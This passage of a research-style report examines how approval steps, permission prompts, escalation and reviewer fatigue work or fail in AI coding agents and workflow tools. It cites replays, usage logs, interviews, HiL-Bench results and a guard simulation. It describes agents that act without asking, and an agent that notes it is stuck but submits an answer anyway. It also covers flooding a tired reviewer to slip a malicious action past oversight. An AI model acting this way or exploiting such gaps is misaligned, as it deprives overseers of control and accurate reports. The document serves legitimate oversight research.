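Software without AI can have similar trouble. In *When the task with join is paused*, houguangqiang reported that a workflow in the Mistral workflow engine stayed marked as running after a pause at a join and never resumed properly. Not all agent frameworks showed the fault. OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph lost no approved actions in the replays that the researchers counted as valid.

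### An approval that went out of date

Some approvals should lapse before the software acts on them. The researchers tested this with banking tools in Agno 3.1.12, a framework that asks a person to confirm individual tool calls. The person approved a transfer only if a certain reserve would remain in the account.

Suppose an account holds $1,000, and the customer approves a $400 transfer on condition that at least $500 remains. The approval is reasonable because the transfer would leave $600 at that point. Before the agent resumes, another authorised payment of $200 settles. The transfer would now leave $400, which no longer meets the condition, so the software should stop and ask again.

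Agno made the transfer anyway in all four such runs with each model. The customer had decided correctly, so these are failures of the software. Two of the GPT-6.1-Sol runs ended in an error from the model's provider, but only after the transfer had gone through, which shows why a tester should keep runs that crash.

In a related test, the person approved one transfer, then withdrew that approval in a new message and approved a different transfer. In all four runs per model that began with an approval, Agno executed the first transfer before the agent processed the new message. The framework stores a confirmation separately from the conversation, so a later message does not cancel it. The researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the three models, so these results are better evidence about Agno than about differences between models.

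Several designs try to keep an approval tied to the action it covers. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call when it asks for approval and later resumes from that copy, so the agent can't change the amount or the recipient in the meantime. Saving the call would not help with the reserve, because the transfer itself never changed.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check immediately before the action. A separate component compares the action with the stored approval and blocks it if the content or policy version has changed, or if the run skipped the required approval step. This would stop an agent from editing a document after a person had approved it. But the listed checks don't include the current account balance, so the transfer would probably pass unless the team added a check for the reserve.

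The check also works only if the agent has no other way to act. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run terminal commands with access to the user's credentials, so an agent could bypass the check. They tested the design on synthetic plans and 271,035 recorded traces but did not compare it with an approval system in use.

### A reject branch that wrote "Approved"

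The last set of replays tested workflows that people had built and published for n8n, a tool for connecting services into automated sequences. In these workflows, the person's answer should determine which steps run next. The researchers selected 100 workflows from an archive of 5,606, favouring those with an approval path they could interpret. They fixed the content that reached the approval step, intercepted outgoing requests so that they had no real effect, and ran each workflow with both answers.

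Only 59 of the 100 gave a usable comparison. Of the other 41, 33 did not reach an end point in the replay, and the researchers excluded eight because the Approve run did not work as a control or the two runs were not comparable. After Reject, 55 of the 59 suppressed the protected effect and four carried it out.

Three of the four never checked the person's answer. Whatever the person chose, one sent a response to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. All three contained an approval step, so they would have passed a check for only the presence of that step.

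The fault in the fourth workflow, number 11526 in the archive, is harder to catch because most of the workflow worked. When the person selected Reject, the workflow correctly entered its reject branch, but that branch then wrote a record with the status "Approved". A log of which branch ran would look right, but anyone who later relied on the record would treat the rejected item as approved. The researchers describe the result as [1, 1], meaning that the protected effect occurred after both Approve and Reject. They changed only the word "Approved" in the reject branch to "Pending", ran the pair again and got the correct result, [1, 0].

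Before running such a pair, the tester has to establish what Reject is supposed to do. According to CrewAI's documentation, a negative answer in one of its interfaces means that the agent should retry the task, so an agent that runs the task again after a "no" is behaving as documented. Another CrewAI feature has a language model convert the person's free-text reply into one of several fixed outcomes. A test of that feature should include replies such as "fine, but leave out the second one", since the conversion could drop the qualification before any approval rule applies.

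### Finding where the answer was lost

If an approved cancellation never happens, the model may not have requested it, or the framework may have dropped the request. To find the cause of a failure like this, the researchers compare four records in order: the person's decision, the calls the model generated, the calls the framework ran, and the change in the system's state. The first record that doesn't match the decision shows where to start the repair.

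| Case | Calls generated | What ran | Where to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cancels order A and asks again about approved order B | A only | A only | The model's instructions or its list of pending work |
| One reply approves two cancellations in ADK | Both | One | How the framework matches approvals to calls |
| The reserve is gone when Agno resumes | The transfer | The transfer | A check of the conditions before the call runs |
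| A person rejects an item in workflow 11526 | Fixed by the test | A record marked "Approved" | The value written by the reject branch |

This comparison needs a separate entry for each stage. *Agentao* (2026), a design for agent software, records the permission decision, the start of the tool and its final outcome as separate events. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) links the request, decision and result through a shared identifier. It also writes an error record if an approved action can no longer run, for instance because its target file has disappeared, which keeps the failure from being mistaken for a lost approval.

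Replaying the case after a repair tests whether the diagnosis was right. For CrewAI, the researchers modified a copy of the source code to restore the record of which branches a join was waiting for and to process the remaining branches and routers. The modified copy completed all 672 approved actions, compared with 336 before. They made the changes together, so the replay doesn't show whether one alone would have been enough. The paper also gives no count of refusals for the modified copy. That count matters because code that resumes paused steps could also resume one that a person had denied.

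The researchers also tested their diagnostic rules on 120 artificial faults and 20 clean records, and the rules classified all 140 correctly. The researchers had specified the kinds of fault in advance, so this shows that the rules work as written. Real runs may contain several faults at once, and fixing the first can expose another.

### How far the results reach

The researchers chose cases where they expected trouble, and they wrote the approval scenarios themselves, so these percentages don't estimate how often approvals fail in everyday use. The four failures among 59 workflows have a 95% Wilson interval of 2.7% to 16.2%, but it doesn't account for how the researchers selected the workflows. The 672 CrewAI approvals cover only 37 different actions by 20 simulated customers, so they provide far less information than 672 unrelated cases would.

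The selection matters much less for showing that a fault exists. One reproducible pair in which Reject and Approve lead to the same result is enough to show that the answer doesn't affect the workflow. The evidence on causes is also stronger than the evidence on frequency, because the researchers could hold everything else fixed and, in two cases, remove the fault by changing the suspected code.

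*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* does not cover the approval prompts in three widely used tools, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. *Approve What, Exactly?* includes manual test procedures for all three, but its researchers did not run them. Neither study therefore shows directly whether a developer who denies the deletion of old_results in one of these tools would prevent it.

Software versions also change quickly. CrewAI released version 1.15.37 on 7 November 2026, and Releasebot's *CrewAI Release Notes* (2026) list several later versions, up to 1.15.45 on 24 November. Version 1.15.41 keeps the outputs of earlier steps when a workflow resumes after human feedback. The fault in the replays was similar, but those workflows had kept their data and lost track of the remaining work. The listed entries include nothing about an approved step that fails to run. In June, CrewAI had already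 repaired a related problem with steps that wait on several sources.

Google has updated ADK from 2.14.0, the version tested, to 2.15.1, but does not appear to have responded publicly to the finding about combined approvals. Until a fix is confirmed, teams can send each approval as a separate reply, which avoids the fault in the tested version. The n8n failures come from individual workflows, so updating n8n would not necessarily correct them. A team can check whether its own setup is affected by running the paired replay on the versions it uses and repeating it after each upgrade.

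## Logs and interviews from agents in use

A replay shows what the software does with an answer the tester supplies. To learn which answers people give in their own work, researchers need logs of that work or interviews with the people doing it. A developer who wrongly approves deleting old_results in ordinary use loses last year's measurements, so the developer has a reason to be careful that a paid tester doesn't. The developer also has existing habits and settings, such as a rule written months ago to stop the agent asking about deletions.

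Logs can cover far more people than an experiment. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026 to study how expertise affects work with a coding agent. But logs rarely contain reference answers, and people choose their own tasks and settings. If one group of users suffers less harm than another, those choices may be the cause rather than better oversight.

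### Approvals and plan rejections

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, but the two rates would probably differ even if people read both with equal care. A plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject it only because they prefer another approach. Rejecting a bad plan also prevents the bad commands that would have followed from it, so later requests should be safer.

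The denial rate depends on the share of requests that are harmful (h), the catch rate (C) and the false-denial rate (F):

denial rate = h × C + (1 − h) × F

A log of approvals gives only the left side of this equation. In each row of the table, people deny 300 of 10,000 hypothetical requests.

| Situation | Harmful requests | Harmful, denied | Harmless, denied | Harmful, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
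| Good agent, careful people | 100 | 90 | 210 | 10 |
| Good agent, people denying at random | 100 | 3 | 297 | 97 |
| Bad agent, inattentive people | 1,000 | 136 | 164 | 864 |

The approval rate is 97% in every row, but the number of harmful actions that get through ranges from 10 to 864.

### Actions that no longer trigger a request

The 97% also leaves out actions that people have allowed in advance. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, a share that was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python script can also delete files or send data.

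It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone with a rule has one that lets the agent run almost anything. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all active users have one that broad.

About 62% of users have turned on the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. 25% of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Some of those sessions may run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a deletion can't reach anything valuable, but the published figures don't count them separately.

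Harmful actions that a rule allows automatically are gaps, and such rules also distort the approval rate. Suppose a developer answers 1,000 requests and denies 30, then writes a rule that automatically allows 500 of the routine ones. The same 30 denials now come from only 500 answered requests, so the approval rate falls from 97% to 94%. The developer looks more careful, although they review nothing new and half the actions now run without their seeing them.

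### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared sessions in which people approved agents' actions with sessions in which auto mode approved them. These actions came from agents in ordinary use, unlike the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded each one on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured how severe the harm was, from overwriting a scratch file (0) through deleting rows from a production database (7) to leaking a company's entire source code (10). The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that the analysis could exclude harm the user had requested.

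At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level the company tested. The company gives no session counts, so readers can't calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't establish which mode had the higher overall rate of serious harm. Suppose 100,000 sessions ran in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At the reported percentages, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate whenever the pipeline flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times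 as often as manual ones. Anthropic reports neither the flagging rates nor what triggers a flag. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, the attempts that auto mode blocks would add harmless sessions to its flagged total and lower its percentage.

The users also chose their mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes how Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, makes that choice. He uses auto mode for most of his work but checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because more of them involve systems where such accidents can happen, which could make manual approval look less safe than it is. Medical researchers call a similar problem confounding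 by indication, in which patients who receive the stronger drug may die more often because doctors give it to the sickest.

Other differences could work against auto mode. Its sessions may run unwatched for hours, which gives each one more chances to go wrong. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck about an agent he left working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

Even in the manual sessions, a person may never have seen the harmful action, because an allow rule could have let it through. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow rules, so the comparison is partly between two sets of rules as well as between people and a classifier. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to share their data for training and analysis, and those users may work differently from companies that refuse. The results also depend on how the grading model judged what the user had asked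 for, and Anthropic doesn't report that people checked those grades.

The comparison is still a reason to doubt that manual approval is safer for ordinary users, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents. A company changing its default could measure this by switching accounts to the new default in random order and checking a random sample of all sessions, flagged or not, for serious harm.

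### How supervision changes with experience

People can supervise an agent by approving each action, or by letting it run and interrupting when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how the balance between the two differs with experience. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

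Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise agents rather than give up supervising them. The figures are consistent with this, but they compare people at different levels of experience and don't necessarily show how any one person changed. The analysis covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025 and appeared in the data the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted agents from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could also explain the rise in interruptions.

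An interruption is also weak evidence that someone prevented harm. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had received enough help to continue alone. The common reasons listed don't include preventing a dangerous action, but the list is incomplete and some corrections may have prevented one.

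The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches 35% of the time and to get approval before acting 11% of the time. These stops can reduce how much people need to watch the agent, but Anthropic warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The stops also depend on the agent being uncertain, so an agent that confidently reads "old" as "no longer needed" has no reason to ask about the measurements.

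Anthropic can see much less outside Claude Code. It sampled nearly a million tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models, and used Claude to classify from the context whether a person was involved. Claude detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes detected involvement where there was none. However, the estimates may miss later reviews by a customer's staff, which Anthropic can't see.

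### What developers say they check

Logs record that someone approved a change but not what convinced them it was safe. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers directly, in interviews of about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used coding agents at work, twelve of them every day, and thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience.

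The developers supervised their agents at four stages. Before starting, some wrote instruction files or lists of forbidden commands, while others kept the default settings. They then drafted a plan with the agent and broke the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent run and did most of their checking afterwards. The researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the division into stages partly reflects their questions.

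Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people seldom watched agents work because small tasks finished quickly. When developers did notice a problem, they often relied on a rough cue, such as an unusually long run. This fits Anthropic's data, in which 17% of interruptions concerned slow or excessive work. One developer found that correcting an agent partway through a task didn't work, and preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

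For finished work, the interviews revealed four shortcuts:

- Developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between."
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, since test results are easier to review than code.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations or the names of new functions for anything odd.
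- They trusted the agent more in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in the programming language Go a month after knowing none of it. Another gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when they agreed.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. The interviews can't show how many errors reviewers miss by using them, but some reviewers in the laboratory studies missed errors because they relied on passing tests or a plausible process. Agreement between two agents is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the same folder name, such as old_results, could mislead both.

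Developers checked the agent's work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Averaging approval rates over both kinds of work hides this difference.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all the developers had generous access to tools. People might exaggerate how careful they are when talking to researchers from their own employer, so the shortcuts they admitted to are more believable than their claims of thoroughness. The interviews also predate auto mode and involved fairly small tasks, so the findings may not apply well to people who leave agents running overnight.

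Test designers can plant errors that these shortcuts would miss. For example, an agent could depart from an approved plan in one step, or write code that passes its tests but mishandles a case they omit. Giving the same defect to people who know the programming language and people who don't would show how much harder it is to catch without knowing the language.

### Warning signs in the logs

Mitchell and colleagues propose three signs that might reveal tired reviewers in ordinary logs, without the effort of planting cases: review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, review time doesn't increase as the agent's actions become more complex, or people disagree with the agent less often over time. They offer these as ideas for monitoring, and nobody appears to have validated any of them against errors that people overseeing agents caught or missed.

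Review times can fall simply because people learn. Someone who has seen the same test command thirty times can recognise it in a second. The laboratory evidence linking review time to detection is also mixed. A sudden drop in one person's review time is a reason to look at those decisions, but it doesn't show that any were wrong.

The second sign requires a measure of complexity, and the obvious ones, such as length, are misleading. The command `rm -rf old_results` is much shorter than a 300-line edit to a help page but deserves more thought. A log may also miss thinking done before the approval. The developers in the interviews put much of their effort into planning, so they could quickly approve a complicated change after discussing it with the agent for half an hour. In Anthropic's customer data, human involvement was lower on complex tasks, which is consistent with weaker scrutiny, but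 the data show only whether a person took part, not how closely they looked.

A falling rate of disagreement may only mean that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks succeeded, so this isn't independent proof that the agent improved. Still, a monitor that tracked only interventions would have raised an alarm, even though the agent may have been getting better.

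Mitchell and colleagues adapt this sign from research on alert fatigue in medicine. The easy response for a clinician tired of warnings is to dismiss them, which counts as overriding the system, while a developer tired of permission requests can most easily approve them, which counts as agreeing with it. Fatigue would therefore raise the override rate in a clinic and lower it in a coding session, so researchers can't simply copy a threshold from one setting to the other.

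Product changes can also produce all three signs. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions under auto mode than under the previous default. A team that compared its logs from July and September 2026 could see a sharp fall in human decisions without any change in how carefully people made them. The requests that still reached a person would also be different, so trends are meaningful only within one version and one set of permission rules.

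The number of earlier requests in the session is the log entry most closely linked to detection so far. The evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, but it compares different people. Anthropic published no review times or override rates from that experiment, but a similar experiment could show whether these change when detection does.

A team could validate a sign of tiredness by planting harmful requests at random times and recording whether the sign was present just before each one. If people caught 40% of the requests when the sign was absent and 20% when it was present, about 80 independent planted requests in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If twelve developers each received one planted request a month, collecting all 160 would take more than a year. The analysis should compare each person with themselves where possible, since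 someone who naturally reads fast could otherwise be classified as always tired.

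## Tests and models of escalation

A developer who isn't sure about a request involving the old_results folder can pass it to the colleague who took the measurements. Ordinary logs seldom show whether doing so would have saved the folder, because the first reviewer decides most cases alone. Teams can test whether escalation helps by staging cases that should be passed on. Researchers have also modeled when escalation is worthwhile and what happens to reviewers who receive too many cases.

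### Escalating too little and too much

Agents and first reviewers escalate too little when they settle cases that needed someone with more authority or knowledge, and too much when they pass on cases they could have settled correctly. The rate of under-escalation is the share of cases needing escalation that nobody escalated. The rate of over-escalation is the share of all other cases that somebody escalated. Testers need to measure both, because an agent that escalates everything never under-escalates.

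*Act or Escalate?* (2026), a study of how language models make this choice, weighs the cost of carrying out a wrong decision against the labour cost of asking a person. If the person always answers correctly, the agent should escalate when

chance of being wrong × cost of a wrong action > cost of asking

Suppose asking the colleague takes five minutes, and repeating the measurements would take two working weeks, or 4,800 minutes. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that the deletion is wrong exceeds about 0.1%. For a folder of build output that takes ten minutes to regenerate, the threshold is 50%.

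The threshold for asking a person rises if that person may miss the danger. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, prevents 13.6% of the expected loss, so the chance of harm has to be about seven times as high as with a perfect reviewer before asking is worthwhile. For a dangerous action, that is a reason to find a better reviewer or block the action, not to let the agent go ahead.

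The rule also requires an agent that can judge how likely it is to be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* tests models on tasks built from records of human decisions, including loan approval and content moderation. Overconfident models acted on decisions they should have escalated, while underconfident models escalated decisions they could have handled. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) finds the same problem in simulations where a weaker model hands difficult tasks to a stronger one. The weaker model keeps updating its estimated chance of success, and the method fails when those estimates are unreliable.

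### Six measures of a handover

Escalating the right case achieves little if the handover goes badly. Hsu and colleagues consider this the main risk for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help only when they are uncertain or meet a defined hazard. Their example is an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades but escalates any alert that involves a restricted security or an unknown pattern. They propose six measures for such agents, applied here to the deletion request:

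| Measure | What to check |
|---|---|
| Trigger accuracy | Whether the agent escalates a folder with no second copy and handles one with a backup itself |
| Time to acknowledgement | How long the colleague takes to confirm having seen the request |
| Time to competent control | How long it takes until the colleague understands the case and can stop the deletion |
| Information transferred | Whether the message includes the folder's contents, its backup status and the user's instruction |
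| State preservation | Whether the folder and the agent's unfinished work are intact when the colleague takes over |
| Actions during the delay | What the agent did while it waited |

Acknowledgement can come long before control. The colleague may tap "seen" on a phone within ten seconds but need twenty minutes to reach a computer and look inside the folder. A tester could count control as starting when the colleague can correctly describe the agent's proposed action and has a working way to stop it.

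Average acknowledgement time makes a team look faster than it is when it excludes unanswered requests, which have no acknowledgement time. The share of requests acknowledged before the deadline avoids this problem, which matters because late notification also occurs in real incidents.

Hsu and colleagues propose these measures but don't report results or set thresholds. They also argue that an agent with a well-tested way of stopping safely and no human fallback may be safer than one that relies on an unreliable person. That seems right when stopping does no harm.

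### A drill with an absent reviewer

In one possible test, an agent clearing space on a shared disk proposes deleting the folder old_results. The rules require the project lead's approval, but the testers have arranged for the lead to be away. It is unclear whether the results are still needed, because a note in the folder labels them "superseded" but someone opened one of the files last week. If the lead doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the software should pass the case to the colleague who took the measurements, who then has 30 minutes to answer. The testers use a copy of the folder so that a mistake won't delete the original files.

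Before the drill, independent judges inspect the folder and agree on the reference answer, which here is to deny the deletion until someone confirms that a second copy exists. The first deadline always passes without an answer. The verdict depends on what happens next:

| What happens | Verdict | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague receives both pieces of evidence and denies the deletion, and the folder survives | Pass | Nothing |
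| The colleague receives both pieces of evidence but approves the deletion | Failure | The colleague's training or the layout of the request |
| The colleague denies the deletion, but the software has already treated the lead's silence as consent | Failure | The default after a missed deadline |
| The colleague sees only the folder's name | Gap | The handover message |
| The software keeps messaging the lead until the final deadline, and the folder survives | Gap | The escalation route |
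| The software keeps messaging the lead, then deletes the folder | Gap, with harm recorded for the system | The escalation route and the default |

If the agent deletes the folder without asking anyone, the case counts as a gap in review and as the agent escalating too little.

Tallam's design would block the folder's deletion if nobody replied. That default protects the measurements, but the disk may fill up while everyone is away, and other programs may then lose data. The team therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent should do while it waits, such as pausing the jobs that write to the disk. Testers should also check whether the agent freed space another way, such as by deleting a different folder.

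A system that forwards every request to the colleague would pass this drill. To detect that, the team should also stage a case the lead could settle alone, such as deleting a folder with a confirmed backup, on a day when the lead is present. The team should not announce either drill, because people who expect a test will watch their messages more closely.

### Do agents ask for help at the right moment?

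Benchmarks can test whether agents ask at all, and can do so on a much larger scale than drills because software takes the person's place. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses 300 adapted tasks, half programming and half database queries. In each task, annotators created three to five "blockers" by removing or obscuring information the agent needed. One query, for example, refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

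The agent can put questions to a tool called `ask_human`. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it replies that the question is irrelevant. Two rates measure how well the agent asks:

- Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions
- Recall = blockers resolved ÷ all blockers

The benchmark combines them into a single score, Ask-F1:

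Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This formula penalises an agent that asks about everything. If a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them with 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table compares models that received all the information with models that had to ask for it. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

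| Model | Queries: all information | Queries: had to ask | Ask-F1 | Programming: all information | Programming: had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

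The paper's text gives slightly different best scores, 38% for queries and 12% for programming, but the drop is large either way. The pass rates make it look as if the models asked less often than they did, because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the queries. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each blocker, it would resolve all four in a typical task about 14% of the time.

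The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. Gemini detected more of what was missing in the queries but asked broad or poorly aimed questions. In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A team that keeps such reasoning could search it for cases the agent should have escalated, but the search would miss cases where the agent detected no problem.

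Most blockers became apparent only during the work. When Claude could read a query task but not explore the database, it resolved 11% of the blockers. Checking an agent's instructions for ambiguity before it starts would therefore miss many of the questions it needs to ask later.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a bonus for the share of blockers it found. Its questions and pass rates improved on new tasks, and training on queries also helped with programming. Without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A team whose experts are busy might want a higher threshold.

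The benchmark tests only the first of the six handover measures, because its simulated person is always available, answers immediately and is never wrong. Every task contains blockers, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone over a task that needed no help. The blockers concern unclear requirements more than dangerous actions. The models tested date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

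### How often to confirm the steps of a long task

Even an agent that asks good questions can make mistakes it doesn't notice. Scheduled checks can catch these, but checking every step takes time, and checking only at the end may mean redoing everything. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled this trade-off after watching eight people supervise agents. The participants usually checked the result and, if it was wrong, looked back through the steps for the first error, corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

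In the model, each step has its own chance of success, and one error spoils everything after it. Ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time produce a correct result only about 35% of the time. If the last check was after step i and the next is after step j, the expected time spent on checking and repair is

confirmation time + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of (chance that the first error is at m) × (time to diagnose steps i + 1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j)

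The model adds the expected time for the rest of the task, then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest total.

Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end. Their 48 participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased task time by 4.5% when the error came late.

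The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the comparison appears to cover only tasks with an error. The success rates in the model imply that about a third of tasks would have none, and extra checks on those tasks would only add time. The participants also didn't try other schedules, such as a check every four steps, so the experiment is stronger evidence for checking partway through than for the model's choice of when to check.

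The larger problem for safety is that the model counts only time. It assumes the agent can fix any error by redoing the work, which is false if the agent has deleted the only copy of a folder. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, but participants missed an error in five of the preliminary study's 40 trials.

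### A simulation in which more oversight does more harm

More frequent requests can also cause approval fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this for an automated guard that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person.

Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Many are deliberately hard to classify. Deleting `node_modules` looks dangerous but is usually harmless, because a developer can easily regenerate the folder. Other commands are disguised to look harmless. The guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to the reviewer.

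Each decision has a cost:

| Turan's label | Run automatically | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Block | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, escalating almost everything gives the lowest total penalty. Running one action that should have been blocked adds 49 points more than escalating it, while running all 42 safe actions automatically avoids only 42 points. The guard would have to be almost perfect to justify running many actions without review, and it could catch every dangerous action only by escalating nearly every safe one too. Turan chose the penalties, and a smaller penalty for the worst errors would favour less escalation.

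Turan then replaces the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

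A dangerous action can now get through because the guard lets it run or because the tired reviewer approves it. Turan tried many thresholds to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
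| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best policy lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with about 47 when everything goes to the reviewer. Safety therefore improves with more escalation up to a point and then declines.

Under the same assumption, an attacker can hide one malicious action behind many harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, adding 50 harmless actions gives the attack a 40% chance of success. If it escalates 26%, the attack always fails until the attacker has added about 100. The attack always fails at first because the model assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake.

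### What the curve depends on

Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue function and isn't a finding about real people. But fatigue alone would not produce it. Less escalation helps only if the guard removes harmless requests more often than dangerous ones. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread and the guard chose at random which actions to escalate, escalating everything would be best, because even the most tired reviewer in the simulation stops 20% of dangerous actions, while automatic approval stops none.

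The order of the actions also matters. If the dangerous actions were evenly spread through the queue, the formula implies that full escalation at a capacity of 25 would let through about 51% of them. Turan's figure of 57% suggests that they came somewhat late. Repeating the simulation with the actions in many random orders would show how much the result depends on order.

The labels are also uncertain, since they are one person's judgments. To see how contestable they were, Turan had a language model label the actions as three personas, a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who strictly followed compliance rules. Agreement among the personas, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, and the majority label matched Turan's for 74% of actions. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. The instructions gave the personas different attitudes to risk, which caused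 some of the disagreement, so the kappa doesn't show how far human reviewers would agree.

### Earlier research on deferring to experts

The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from research on learning to defer, in which software learns both to make decisions and to identify which cases to leave to an expert. The standard method minimises total errors, counting the expert's errors on the cases passed on and the software's errors on the rest. Most versions assume the expert's accuracy stays constant. Turan also draws on DeCCaF, a 2024 method that divides cases among several experts and limits how many each receives.

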